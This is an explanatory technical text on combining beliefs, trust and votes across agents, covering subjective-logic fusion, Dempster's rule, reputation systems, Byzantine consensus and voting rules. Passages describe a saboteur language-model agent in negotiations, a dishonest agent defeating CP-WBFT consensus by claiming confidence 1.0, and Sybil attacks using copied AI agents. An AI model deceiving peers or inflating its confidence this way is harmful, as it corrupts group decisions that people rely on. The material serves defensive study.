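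The constant W determines how quickly evidence replaces the initial ignorance. Jøsang sets it to 2 in *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion*, which for a yes-or-no question makes every underlying frequency equally likely before any evidence arrives. An opinion converts back to the probability b + a·u, where b is the share in favour, u is the undecided share, and a is the fraction of u counted in favour.

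Suppose an agent sends ten requests to a web service, and eight succeed. Its opinion on the claim that a request will succeed is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and with an even prior the probability is 0.75. A second agent also records eight successes and two failures. Merging their opinions is called *fusion*, and *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) distinguishes two situations. If the agents tested the service at different times, *cumulative fusion* adds their evidence. If they looked at the same ten requests, perhaps interpreting them differently, *averaging fusion* averages their evidence.

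| | Supporting and opposing evidence | Opinion (for, against, undecided) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8 and 2 | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.75 |
| Two agents, separate requests | 16 and 4 | (0.73, 0.18, 0.09) | 0.77 |
| Two agents, same requests | 8 and 2 | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.75 |

A program can also merge the opinions without going back to the counts. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the formulas for cumulative fusion:

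$$b=\frac{b_1u_2+b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2},\qquad u=\frac{u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}$$

Each source's belief is multiplied by the other source's undecided share, so the source with more evidence has more influence.

The rise from 0.75 to 0.77 is much smaller than the rise from 0.8 to 0.94 for the contract, although the evidence is independent in both cases, because the questions are different. The web service has a success rate, and more tests with the same proportion of successes make the estimate of that rate firmer without moving it past 0.8. The contract either has a penalty clause or doesn't, and each independent report in favour makes the clause more likely. If a designer applies cumulative fusion to a panel's independent reports on a fixed fact, the merged probability will be too cautious.

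It is also unclear what should count as an observation when the source is a language model. An answer of "80%" doesn't include a number of observations. If the model answers yes in eight of ten runs, the count measures how consistently it answers, and all ten runs may depend on the same misreading of the contract.

Choosing the wrong kind of fusion matters more when there are many sources. If fifty agents report the same ten requests and the program adds their evidence, the undecided share falls from 0.17 to 0.004, even though the evidence still comes from only ten requests. Ouattara and colleagues had a similar problem when they used subjective logic to track how far a neural network's output is based on reliable data. In layers with many inputs, cumulative fusion produced opinions with almost no undecided share, so they used averaging fusion there.

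When averaging fusion combines more than two sources in pairs, the result can depend on the order in which they are merged. If three sources have 12, 12 and 0 supporting observations, their average is 8, but averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 6. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) discusses versions that merge all the sources at once. Subjective logic can also discount an opinion before fusion if its source is not fully trusted.

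### Frequency and confidence in NARS

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a design for a general-purpose reasoning program, stores much the same information as a pair of numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence for and against a statement, and w⁺ is the supporting part, *NARS as an AGI* defines its frequency f and its confidence c as

$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+k}$$

The constant k stands for a fixed amount of future evidence. With k = 2, the record of eight successes in ten requests has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.83. This confidence equals one minus the undecided share in Jøsang's opinion.

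"Confidence" here measures the amount of evidence, not how likely an agent thinks its answer is to be right. A statement with a frequency of 0.5 can have a confidence of 0.99. Wang explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* that high confidence makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence but doesn't mean the belief is closer to the truth.

When NARS has two beliefs about the same statement, its revision rule adds up the evidence. Two separate records, each with eight positive cases out of ten, give a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.91. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang limits this rule to distinct bodies of evidence, which prevents the system from counting the same evidence twice. If the second record is a copy of the first, the confidence should stay at 0.83. A choice rule selects between competing answers without merging them. When the question is how far a statement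 is true, it prefers the answer with the higher confidence.

To enforce the limit, a system needs a record of which inputs each belief came from. AI agents can keep one for documents they retrieve and cite, and a program could then prevent two reports that cite the same page from being added together. Agents can't keep such a record for beliefs that come from training, because a model can't list the texts behind them.

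### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory, an older framework from which subjective logic grew, lets a source divide its belief among sets of answers. A doctor might assign 0.7 to "brain tumour", 0.2 to "tumour or concussion" and 0.1 to the set of all possible diagnoses. The 0.2 supports the pair without favouring either diagnosis, and the 0.1 expresses ignorance. These shares are called *masses*. Dempster's rule merges the masses m₁ and m₂ of two independent sources:

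$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The program multiplies every mass of one source by every mass of the other and assigns each product to the answers the two sets share. If they share none, the program adds the product to K, which measures the conflict. It then discards K and scales up the remaining masses so that they sum to one.

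When two agents each assign 0.8 to yes and 0.2 to no, Dempster's rule multiplies their values to get 0.64 for yes, 0.04 for no and 0.32 for conflict. It then discards the conflict and divides 0.64 by the remaining 0.68, which gives 0.94 for yes, the same result as multiplying the odds. The rule produces more confident results than cumulative fusion does. For example, it merges two opinions that each have 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty into one with 0.86, 0.11 and 0.04.

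In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published a counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a brain tumour a probability of 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. Another gives concussion 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain, although each doctor thought it very unlikely. The conflict K is 0.9999, which means that the rule discards almost everything the doctors reported.

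One reply is that Dempster's rule is meant for a different kind of problem. Jøsang describes it as a conjunction, which keeps only what both sources allow, while the cumulative rule adds their evidence together. Conjunction makes sense for two friends choosing a film. If one will accept only films X and Y, and the other only Y and Z, they should see Y however little either of them likes it. Doctors who estimate probabilities from separate observations are not setting such conditions. Jøsang concedes that the two situations can be hard to tell apart.

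A Bayesian can also defend the result. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for a tumour. If both are right to rule those diagnoses out, only meningitis is left. The conclusion looks absurd because it is hard to believe that the doctors could be so sure.

The result changes completely if each doctor admits a little ignorance by moving 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to the set of all three. Dempster's rule then gives tumour and concussion about 0.49 each and meningitis 0.015, close to what a linear pool would give. This answers Zadeh's objection in principle, but it also shows how fragile the rule is, since changing each report by one percentage point moves meningitis from certain to very unlikely. Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling have the same weakness, because a zero from one source eliminates an answer whatever the others report,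 even though a language model's 0% is seldom reliable enough to justify this.

Checking for strong conflict before merging would catch Zadeh's case, but not every case of this kind. If both doctors assign 0.99 to a tumour and the remaining 0.01 to different diagnoses, K is only 0.02. Dempster's rule still makes the tumour certain, although each doctor had some doubt.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

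The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare pooled AI probabilities with pooled human ones. AI forecasting programs (bots) and professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer the same questions. In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bot team had trailed by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

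For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A deficit of 20 points means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a deficit of 0.26 points means about 0.3% less.

In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), an analysis of the spring round, Wilson describes how Metaculus combined the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the team's probability was the median of its members' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus took the median for each option and rescaled the medians to add up to 100%. For numerical questions, each member gave a probability distribution, and the team's forecast was the average of these distributions (a linear pool).

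A median protects the team against a member's wild error. If five bots report 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.01, the median is 0.7, compared with 0.56 for the linear pool and 0.44 for the logarithmic pool. But a median doesn't reflect how far an unusual forecast is from the others, even when that forecast is right, and it never falls outside the range of the members' forecasts. It suits teams whose members share much of their evidence. That probably describes these bots, since all ten of the best-placed outside bot makers who answered a spring survey used OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and nine used GPT-5.4. Bot makers disagreed about whether extremising helps.

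Adding weaker bots made the team worse. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Performance fell as the team grew beyond ten and levelled off at around fifty. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points. A median changes little when a few forecasts are bad, but it moves when many weak bots make the same mistake. Metaculus had picked the spring's top ten by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the ten-bot team's good result did not come from choosing the winners afterwards.

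Pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, yet the two teams' scores were almost equal. One possible reason is that the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts before the questions closed, so their individual forecasts already had some of the benefit of pooling.

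## How trust passes from one agent to another

An agent often receives a claim from a source it has never dealt with. An assistant checking a contract may query a second agent, which repeats what a third agent found in a legal database. The assistant has a record of the second agent's reliability but not the third's. To use the claim, it needs a rule for how much to trust a source it reaches only through another agent.

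### Discounting a report

In subjective logic, *discounting* weakens a source's opinion according to how far the receiver trusts the source. The trust is itself an opinion, with shares for, against and undecided. Suppose the receiver's trust in the source is (b_T, d_T, u_T) and the source's opinion on the claim is (b, d, u). Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, give Jøsang's formula for the receiver's resulting opinion:

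$$b'=b_T\,b,\qquad d'=b_T\,d,\qquad u'=d_T+u_T+b_T\,u$$

If a source's opinion is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and a receiver's trust in the source is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the share in favour in the receiver's resulting opinion is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the share against is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The undecided share is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. If the receiver passes this opinion to another agent that trusts the receiver to the same degree, the same calculation applies.

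| | For | Against | Undecided | Probability with an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's own opinion | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| After one link | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| After two links | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| After five links | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

As the chain gets longer, the ratio of support to opposition stays at 18 to 1, but the undecided share grows, so the probability moves back towards the prior.

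The formula adds distrust to the undecided share, not to the share against the claim, so a report from a completely distrusted source leaves the receiver undecided. Log-odds weights instead count a vote from an agent that is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite answer. Ignoring a source makes sense if it invents its reports, but reversing its reports makes sense only if it reliably picks the wrong one of two answers. The formula also gives no weight to reports from a source with no record, whose trust opinion is (0, 0, 1), so a newcomer has no influence until someone has tested it.

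A chain also requires two skills. The last agent must know about contracts, but every agent before it only has to be good at choosing whom to believe about them. Trust earned for one skill need not extend to the other. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) makes a similar point about people, who may rely on a LinkedIn contact for career advice but not on an Instagram contact for financial advice.

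### Tests of rival discounting rules

Cerutti and colleagues object to how the standard formula handles a completely certain source. They argue that the receiver should believe such a source's claim exactly as much as it trusts the source. With trust of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), their rule gives an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whereas the standard formula gives (0.8, 0, 0.2). Their rule is right if an untrustworthy report means that the claim is false, but the standard formula is right if such a report is merely uninformative.

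The simplest rule that meets Cerutti and colleagues' requirement also has a flaw. If a source is certain that a claim is false, the receiver becomes certain too, even if it distrusts the source entirely. They therefore designed three further rules, which treat each opinion as a point in a triangle and move the source's point into a region determined by how much the receiver trusts the source.

Simulations compared all four rules with the standard one in networks of 50 agents, each with a random probability of telling the truth. The agents first judged their direct contacts' honesty by questioning them between 2 and 29 times about a fact that everyone knew. One agent then explored the network by asking its contacts about agents it had not met. A contact that lied gave a random opinion.

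Over 12,500 explorations, the best new rule estimated the other agents' honesty with a median error of 0.141, compared with 0.144 for the standard rule. The other three new rules did slightly worse than the standard rule. On a second measure, which compares all three shares of the opinion, the best rule's median distance from the truth was 0.415, compared with 0.585 for the standard rule. This larger gain overstates the improvement, because the "true" opinions had no undecided share, so a rule scores better on this measure if it leaves little undecided, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

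Cerutti and colleagues summarise the two gains as 5% and 56%, but these figures compare sums of ranks, not the sizes of the errors. The experiment also changed the fusion rule together with the discounting rule, so it can't separate their effects. It gives little reason to abandon the standard formula. With either rule, the typical estimate was about 14 percentage points off.

### One source, two chains

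Discounting handles a single chain of trust, but an agent may hear the same claim through several chains. Suppose two assistants read the same report, whose author holds the opinion (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and each passes that opinion to a third agent. The third agent trusts each assistant at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so discounting gives it the opinion (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) twice. If it merges the two with cumulative fusion, which adds up the evidence of independent sources, the undecided share falls from 0.24 to 0.14, even though neither assistant has contributed a new observation.

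| Chains from the same report | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Six chains exactly cancel the discount, and with more than six the receiver becomes more certain than the author. Agreement between assistants can justify some increase in the receiver's certainty, because two assistants that agree are less likely to have garbled the message. But no number of assistants can justify more certainty than the author had.

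The remedy is to trace each chain to its origin and count each origin once. When agents can't identify the origin, as with beliefs learned in training, averaging fusion is the cautious choice.

### Reputation from past accuracy

The trust at the start of a chain has to come from somewhere, and the usual basis is past performance. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published the *beta reputation system* in 2002. It counts an agent's good outcomes r and bad outcomes s, and sets its reputation to

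$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is after r successes and s failures, if all rates were equally plausible at the start. An agent with no record has a reputation of 0.5. The same counts also define an opinion, as they did for the web service, and that opinion can be used directly in the discounting formula.

Agents change, for example when a company updates the model behind them, so the system can give older results less weight by multiplying the old counts by a factor such as 0.9 before it adds each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never add up to more than ten results. An agent with a long run of successes reaches a reputation of 0.92, which falls below 0.5 after seven failures in a row. Without this discounting, an agent with 100 successes would have to fail 100 times before its reputation fell to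 0.5.

Records of this kind work well against agents that misbehave constantly. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), He, Dai and colleagues removed any agent if a detector flagged more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries. In groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, this removed every planted attacker and no honest agents.

### Trust across a whole network

*EigenTrust*, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, computes one reputation score for every member of a network. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members handed out fake files. It works in four steps:

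1. Each member i subtracts its bad experiences with member j from its good ones. A negative result becomes zero.
2. Member i divides these numbers by their sum, which gives shares cᵢⱼ that add up to one. Every member thus has the same total amount of trust to hand out.
3. The program gives every member a starting score and then recalculates. A member's new score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the member that gave it.
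4. The program repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

Praise from a highly trusted member counts for more, and that member's score depends on who praises it. Because each member distributes a fixed total, extra chains can't inflate the overall amount of trust, whereas they can with cumulative fusion.

They can still divert it. Suppose A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to D, B gives all its trust to A, and D and E give all theirs to each other. In every round, a tenth of A's score leaks to D and never returns, so D and E eventually hold everything. To prevent this, EigenTrust sends a fraction a of the total back to a set of members trusted in advance in every round:

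$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here tⱼ is the score of member j, and pⱼ is its share of the advance trust. If A is the only member trusted in advance and a is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for D and 0.08 for E. D and E keep some undeserved trust, but they no longer take over.

Song and Barber list collusion, fake reviews and *Sybil attacks* as the main weaknesses of reputation systems. In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. Anyone who can start another copy of an AI agent can do this easily.

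EigenTrust scores are relative. They add up to one even if every agent is unreliable, so having the highest score doesn't mean an agent is usually right. The ratings must also come from outcomes that someone can check, because if agents rate each other by whether they agree, those that share a mistake will give each other high ratings.

### Trust between negotiating language models

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether language models can form trust from experience and then use it. Five agents negotiated a package of five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each of 20 negotiations, the agents read the transcript and updated a trust score for each counterpart, and only these scores carried over to the next negotiation.

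The agents set their scores by reporting good and bad behaviour to a beta reputation system, filling in a fixed scoring scheme, or using criteria of their own. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two hard bargainers, who hold out for better offers, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Only the beta system stayed above 89% in every condition, though it was not the best method for either model.

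It separated the saboteur from the others mostly by raising the honest agents' scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents reported little negative evidence about it. An honest newcomer would have a similar score, since newcomers start at 0.5.

Good scores alone did not lead to more deals. These are the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in a setting with one hard bargainer and three more accommodating agents:

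| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta reputation scores, no advice on using them | 35.5% |
| The scores from the row above, with advice | 66.0% |
| Beta reputation scores formed and used with advice | 68.5% |
| Advice, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, but random scores | 55.5% |

In the third row, the advice raised the share of deals by 30.5 percentage points with the same scores that had been useless before. The last two rows show that the advice needs accurate scores to have its full effect. Neither differs significantly from the result without any scores. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately in the main setting but gained less. Its best result was a rise from 36.5% to 52.5% in the setting with one hard bargainer, where the advice made no significant difference.

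Sarker and colleagues traced many failures to honest agents overlooking that they all had to vote yes, since the saboteur could be expected to vote no. In the setting with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations included a proposal that was acceptable to every honest agent but lost because one of them held out for more. The agent that held out usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never noticed that its own vote was decisive.

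The experiment has only one saboteur. Trust here means willingness to reach a deal, not accuracy about facts. GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal more than 94% of the time without any trust scores, so the main analysis excludes both models.

### Passing on a vote

An agent can also delegate its vote to a peer it trusts, and that peer can delegate it again, an arrangement called *liquid democracy*. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, applied it to repeated runs of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They ran the model 128 times on each question and divided the runs into 16 groups of eight, each of which votes for its most common answer. A group keeps more of its vote when its eight runs agree more, and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar to its own. Those groups pass on part of what they receive in the same way, until all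 the votes are assigned to answers.

On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, delegation gave the right answer 42.2% of the time and a plurality vote of the groups did so 40.7% of the time. At least one group had the right answer on only 44.7% of the questions, so no method of choosing among the groups' answers could have done much better. On the 8,099 questions without a lopsided vote, delegation corrected a wrong plurality answer 366 times and replaced a right one with a wrong one 185 times.

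Sakai and colleagues also derived when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose k groups choose answer A and m choose answer B, with n groups in total. Groups on side A keep an average share α_A of their votes, and a fraction λ_A of what they pass on goes to side B. With α_B and λ_B defined in the same way for side B, the smaller side wins if

$$n\left(\frac{1-\alpha_A}{\alpha_A}\,\lambda_A-\frac{1-\alpha_B}{\alpha_B}\,\lambda_B\right)>k-m$$

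In one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten groups had unrelated arguments, kept only 29% of their votes and sent 53% of the rest to the other side. The six had very similar arguments, kept 33% and sent 48% of the rest to the other side. This makes the left side of the formula about 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, and the right answer won. Although the formula treats all groups on a side as alike, it predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions won by one of the two leading answers.

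The formula does not depend on which side is right. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The runs within the wrong groups agreed with each other more, so those groups kept more of their votes and won. Delegation helps when runs that reach the right answer reason similarly and runs that reach wrong answers reason differently from each other. It does harm when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Kahng and colleagues that no delegation rule based on local information can outperform direct voting in some cases without risking harm in others.

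P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, was the most useful confidence score in earlier tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues. But for this small model, it was slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment also used a single model, so it doesn't show whether delegation would work between different models.

### Faulty and dishonest agents

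Computer scientists call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty member of a network may send any message at all, including different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The paper proves that the non-faulty members can guarantee agreement only if fewer than one third of all members are faulty. This limit applies when members can't prove to each other who sent a message.

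Three agents can't reliably agree if one of them is faulty. Suppose A tells B to answer yes, but C tells B that A's instruction was no. B can't tell whether A sent two different instructions or C is lying. With four agents, B, C and D tell each other what A sent, and each follows the majority of the three instructions it then has. If C lies, B and D still have two true copies of A's instruction each. If A is faulty, B, C and D all hold the same three instructions and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f faulty agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents.

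A vote with a trusted counter doesn't have this problem, because each agent can submit only one answer. The correct answer wins if more than half of the agents are honest and all the honest agents are right. The stricter limit applies when the agents have no trusted counter and must settle the result among themselves.

The guarantee is also only that honest agents will agree, not that they will be right. Protocols of this kind normally ensure that if all honest agents start with the same answer, they end with it, even if it is wrong.

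### Who should compute the confidence?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a consensus method for language models called CP-WBFT. Each agent sends its answer with a confidence score, which is either a number the agent states or the output of a probe that reads the model's internal activity. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. The program then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

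They tested it with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. With the probe and a fully connected network, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. With stated confidence, it rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 25.7% to 30% on safety.

These results don't overturn the theorem, because the Byzantine agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini, and they reported their confidence honestly. Each test also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because the stronger models tended to get them right and the weaker ones wrong.

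A dishonest agent can defeat the method by claiming a confidence of 1.0. Even if six agents agree on the right answer with an average confidence of 0.95, the single false answer has the higher average. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack and proposes an alternative, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores any confidence the sender claims. The agent discards up to F of the answers that it scores below its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that the designer expects any reliable agent to have.

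The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents was right after six rounds in a fully connected network of seven agents. The first four tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. The last test had four strong agents and three attackers.

| Questions | Strong model | Sender's confidence | Receiver's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o mini | 49.0% | 78.0% |
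| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Receiver-side scoring is clearly safer than trusting the sender, and this holds for a 2026 model. It is less clear whether the agents should have exchanged answers at all. In the HMMT test, each GPT-5.6-sol agent solved every problem alone, so a simple vote at the start would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three. Six rounds of exchange lowered accuracy to 93.3%. On AIME, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 67% to 72% after the exchange, but the strong agents' accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. With seven agents and six rounds, the method also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote.

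### When one flaw affects most agents

Both the classical limit and Lee and colleagues' method require the number of faulty agents to be fixed in advance. Choosing that number is reasonable if faults are independent. Suppose seven agents each fail on 5% of questions, and the protocol tolerates two failures. If the failures are independent, three or more agents fail on the same question about 0.4% of the time. If a shared flaw makes all seven fail on the same questions, the protocol breaks down on 5% of all questions.

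Adding agents doesn't help when they share a flaw. A network of 31 agents tolerates ten failures. If failures are independent, more than ten agents fail together on less than one in a million questions, but with a shared flaw, this still happens on 5% of questions. The network's reliability depends on how many agents a single cause can affect, which the fixed limit on failures doesn't measure.

Receiver-side scoring has the same weakness, because an agent with the flaw is likely to score the shared wrong answer highly and discard the right one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, in which an overconfident agent rejects correct answers from its neighbours and stays wrong.

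Past records also do little to reveal shared errors. Agents that fail together on 5% of questions are right on the other 95%, so their reputations stay high and their reports are given almost full weight. A rule that removes agents only when most of their messages look bad would keep them all. If six of seven agents share the flaw and agents rate each other by agreement, the seventh loses reputation when it correctly disagrees with the others.

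## Voting on several options and on linked claims

With two possible answers and equally weighted votes, there is only one obvious way to count. With three or more answers, agents can rank them, and reasonable ways of counting the same rankings can produce different winners. When agents vote on several claims that depend on each other, the majority verdicts can contradict one another even when each agent's own votes are consistent.

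### Three rules, two winners

Suppose seven agents rank three possible causes of a server failure, A, B and C:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The plurality rule counts only first places, so A wins with three votes against two each for B and C. The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. C wins with nine points, and A and B get six each. A *Condorcet rule* compares the options two at a time and chooses the one that beats every other by a majority. C beats A by 4–3 and B by 5–2, so C wins again. A also loses to B by 4–3, so the plurality winner loses both of its direct comparisons.

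A wins the plurality vote because the four agents that rank it last split their first places between B and C. The same thing happens to repeated runs of one model when a question has several acceptable answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) works out when a single invalid answer wins. If a share ρ of the runs is spread evenly over m valid answers, and all other runs give the same invalid one, the invalid answer is the most common when

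$$m>\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If 60% of runs are valid but split evenly between two valid answers, each gets 30% of the vote and loses to a single invalid answer with 40%. Adding more runs makes the invalid answer more likely to win.

*Instant-runoff voting* eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes, transfers each of its ballots to the next choice listed, and repeats until one option has a majority. In the server example, B and C tie for elimination, and whichever of them remains wins, so A loses either way.

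Sometimes no option beats all the others in direct comparisons. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) illustrates the instant runoff with eight ballots: three rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and three rank c > a > b. Majorities prefer a to b (6–2), b to c (5–3) and c to a (5–3), so the majority preferences form a cycle. The instant runoff picks c, but the Borda count picks a, which scores nine points to c's eight and b's seven. *Copeland's rule*, which counts each option's wins in direct comparisons, produces a three-way tie.

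### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no better rule can remove all these difficulties. His theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without circles. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
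- No single voter dictates the group's ranking.

Plurality fails the second condition, known as independence. If the two agents that rank B first moved B to last place, every agent would still order A and C as before, but C would beat A by 4–3. Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions, but on the eight ballots above it produces a circle instead of a ranking. The theorem means that every rule fails on some set of ballots, though a rule can still work on others.

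### Preferences and facts

Arrow's conditions describe a fair way to combine preferences, such as those of people choosing a holiday destination together, where there is no correct answer apart from what they want. When agents diagnose a server failure, there is a true cause, and the best voting rule is the one that finds it most often. Arrow's independence condition is then less compelling, because an agent's opinion of cause B may indicate how well it understands the fault, and therefore how much to trust its ranking of A and C.

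The best rule for finding a fact depends on how the agents make mistakes. Suppose there is a true ranking, and each agent orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability p, above one half, independently of other pairs and agents. *Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons on the ballots, which is then the ranking most likely to have produced them. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the rule as a maximum-likelihood method under certain models of error. In the server example, C > B > A agrees with 13 of the 21 comparisons and A > C > B with 11. If p is 0.7, the first ranking makes the ballots 5.4 times as likely as the second does. But if a shared misconception leads most agents to rank the true cause last, no way of counting the rankings is likely to recover it.

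Experiments with language models suggest that the choice among ranked voting rules matters little. Wang, Wang and Huang ran small models eight times per question on six sets of questions. They compared a plurality vote over single answers with three rules for ranked answers. One of these, reciprocal rank, gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

| Model | Plurality, single answers | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
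|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5% | 65.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

All three ranked rules beat the plurality vote by 2 to 5 points, but they differ from each other by at most 1.1 points. Asking for a ranking makes the model consider every option before it answers, so part of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the counting. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina and colleagues (2026) had groups of three different models rank the values expressed in ethnographic research material, then combined the results. Majority voting and the Borda count improved on the average single model by almost the same amount.

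Rankings can also come from separate judges. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that combining vote counts with judges' rankings recovered correct answers that were outnumbered among eight candidates. But on questions where most candidates were right, the majority vote did better than the judges' first choice alone in 17.6% of cases and worse in 8.7%.

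### Majorities that contradict each other

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example with three experts who judge three claims about the year 2050. Claim p is that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration, and claim q is that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

| Claim | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Group, by majority |
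|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts (2–1) |
| If p, then q | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts (2–1) |
| q | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects (2–1) |

When a group of experts votes on each claim separately, it can accept p, accept that p implies q, and reject q, even though each expert's views are consistent. The usual names for this problem are the *doctrinal paradox* and the *discursive dilemma* (*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, 2026). A program that splits several agents' reports into claims and takes a vote on each one can produce a report that contradicts itself in the same way.

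Estimates of quantities have the same problem. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, the experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
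| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
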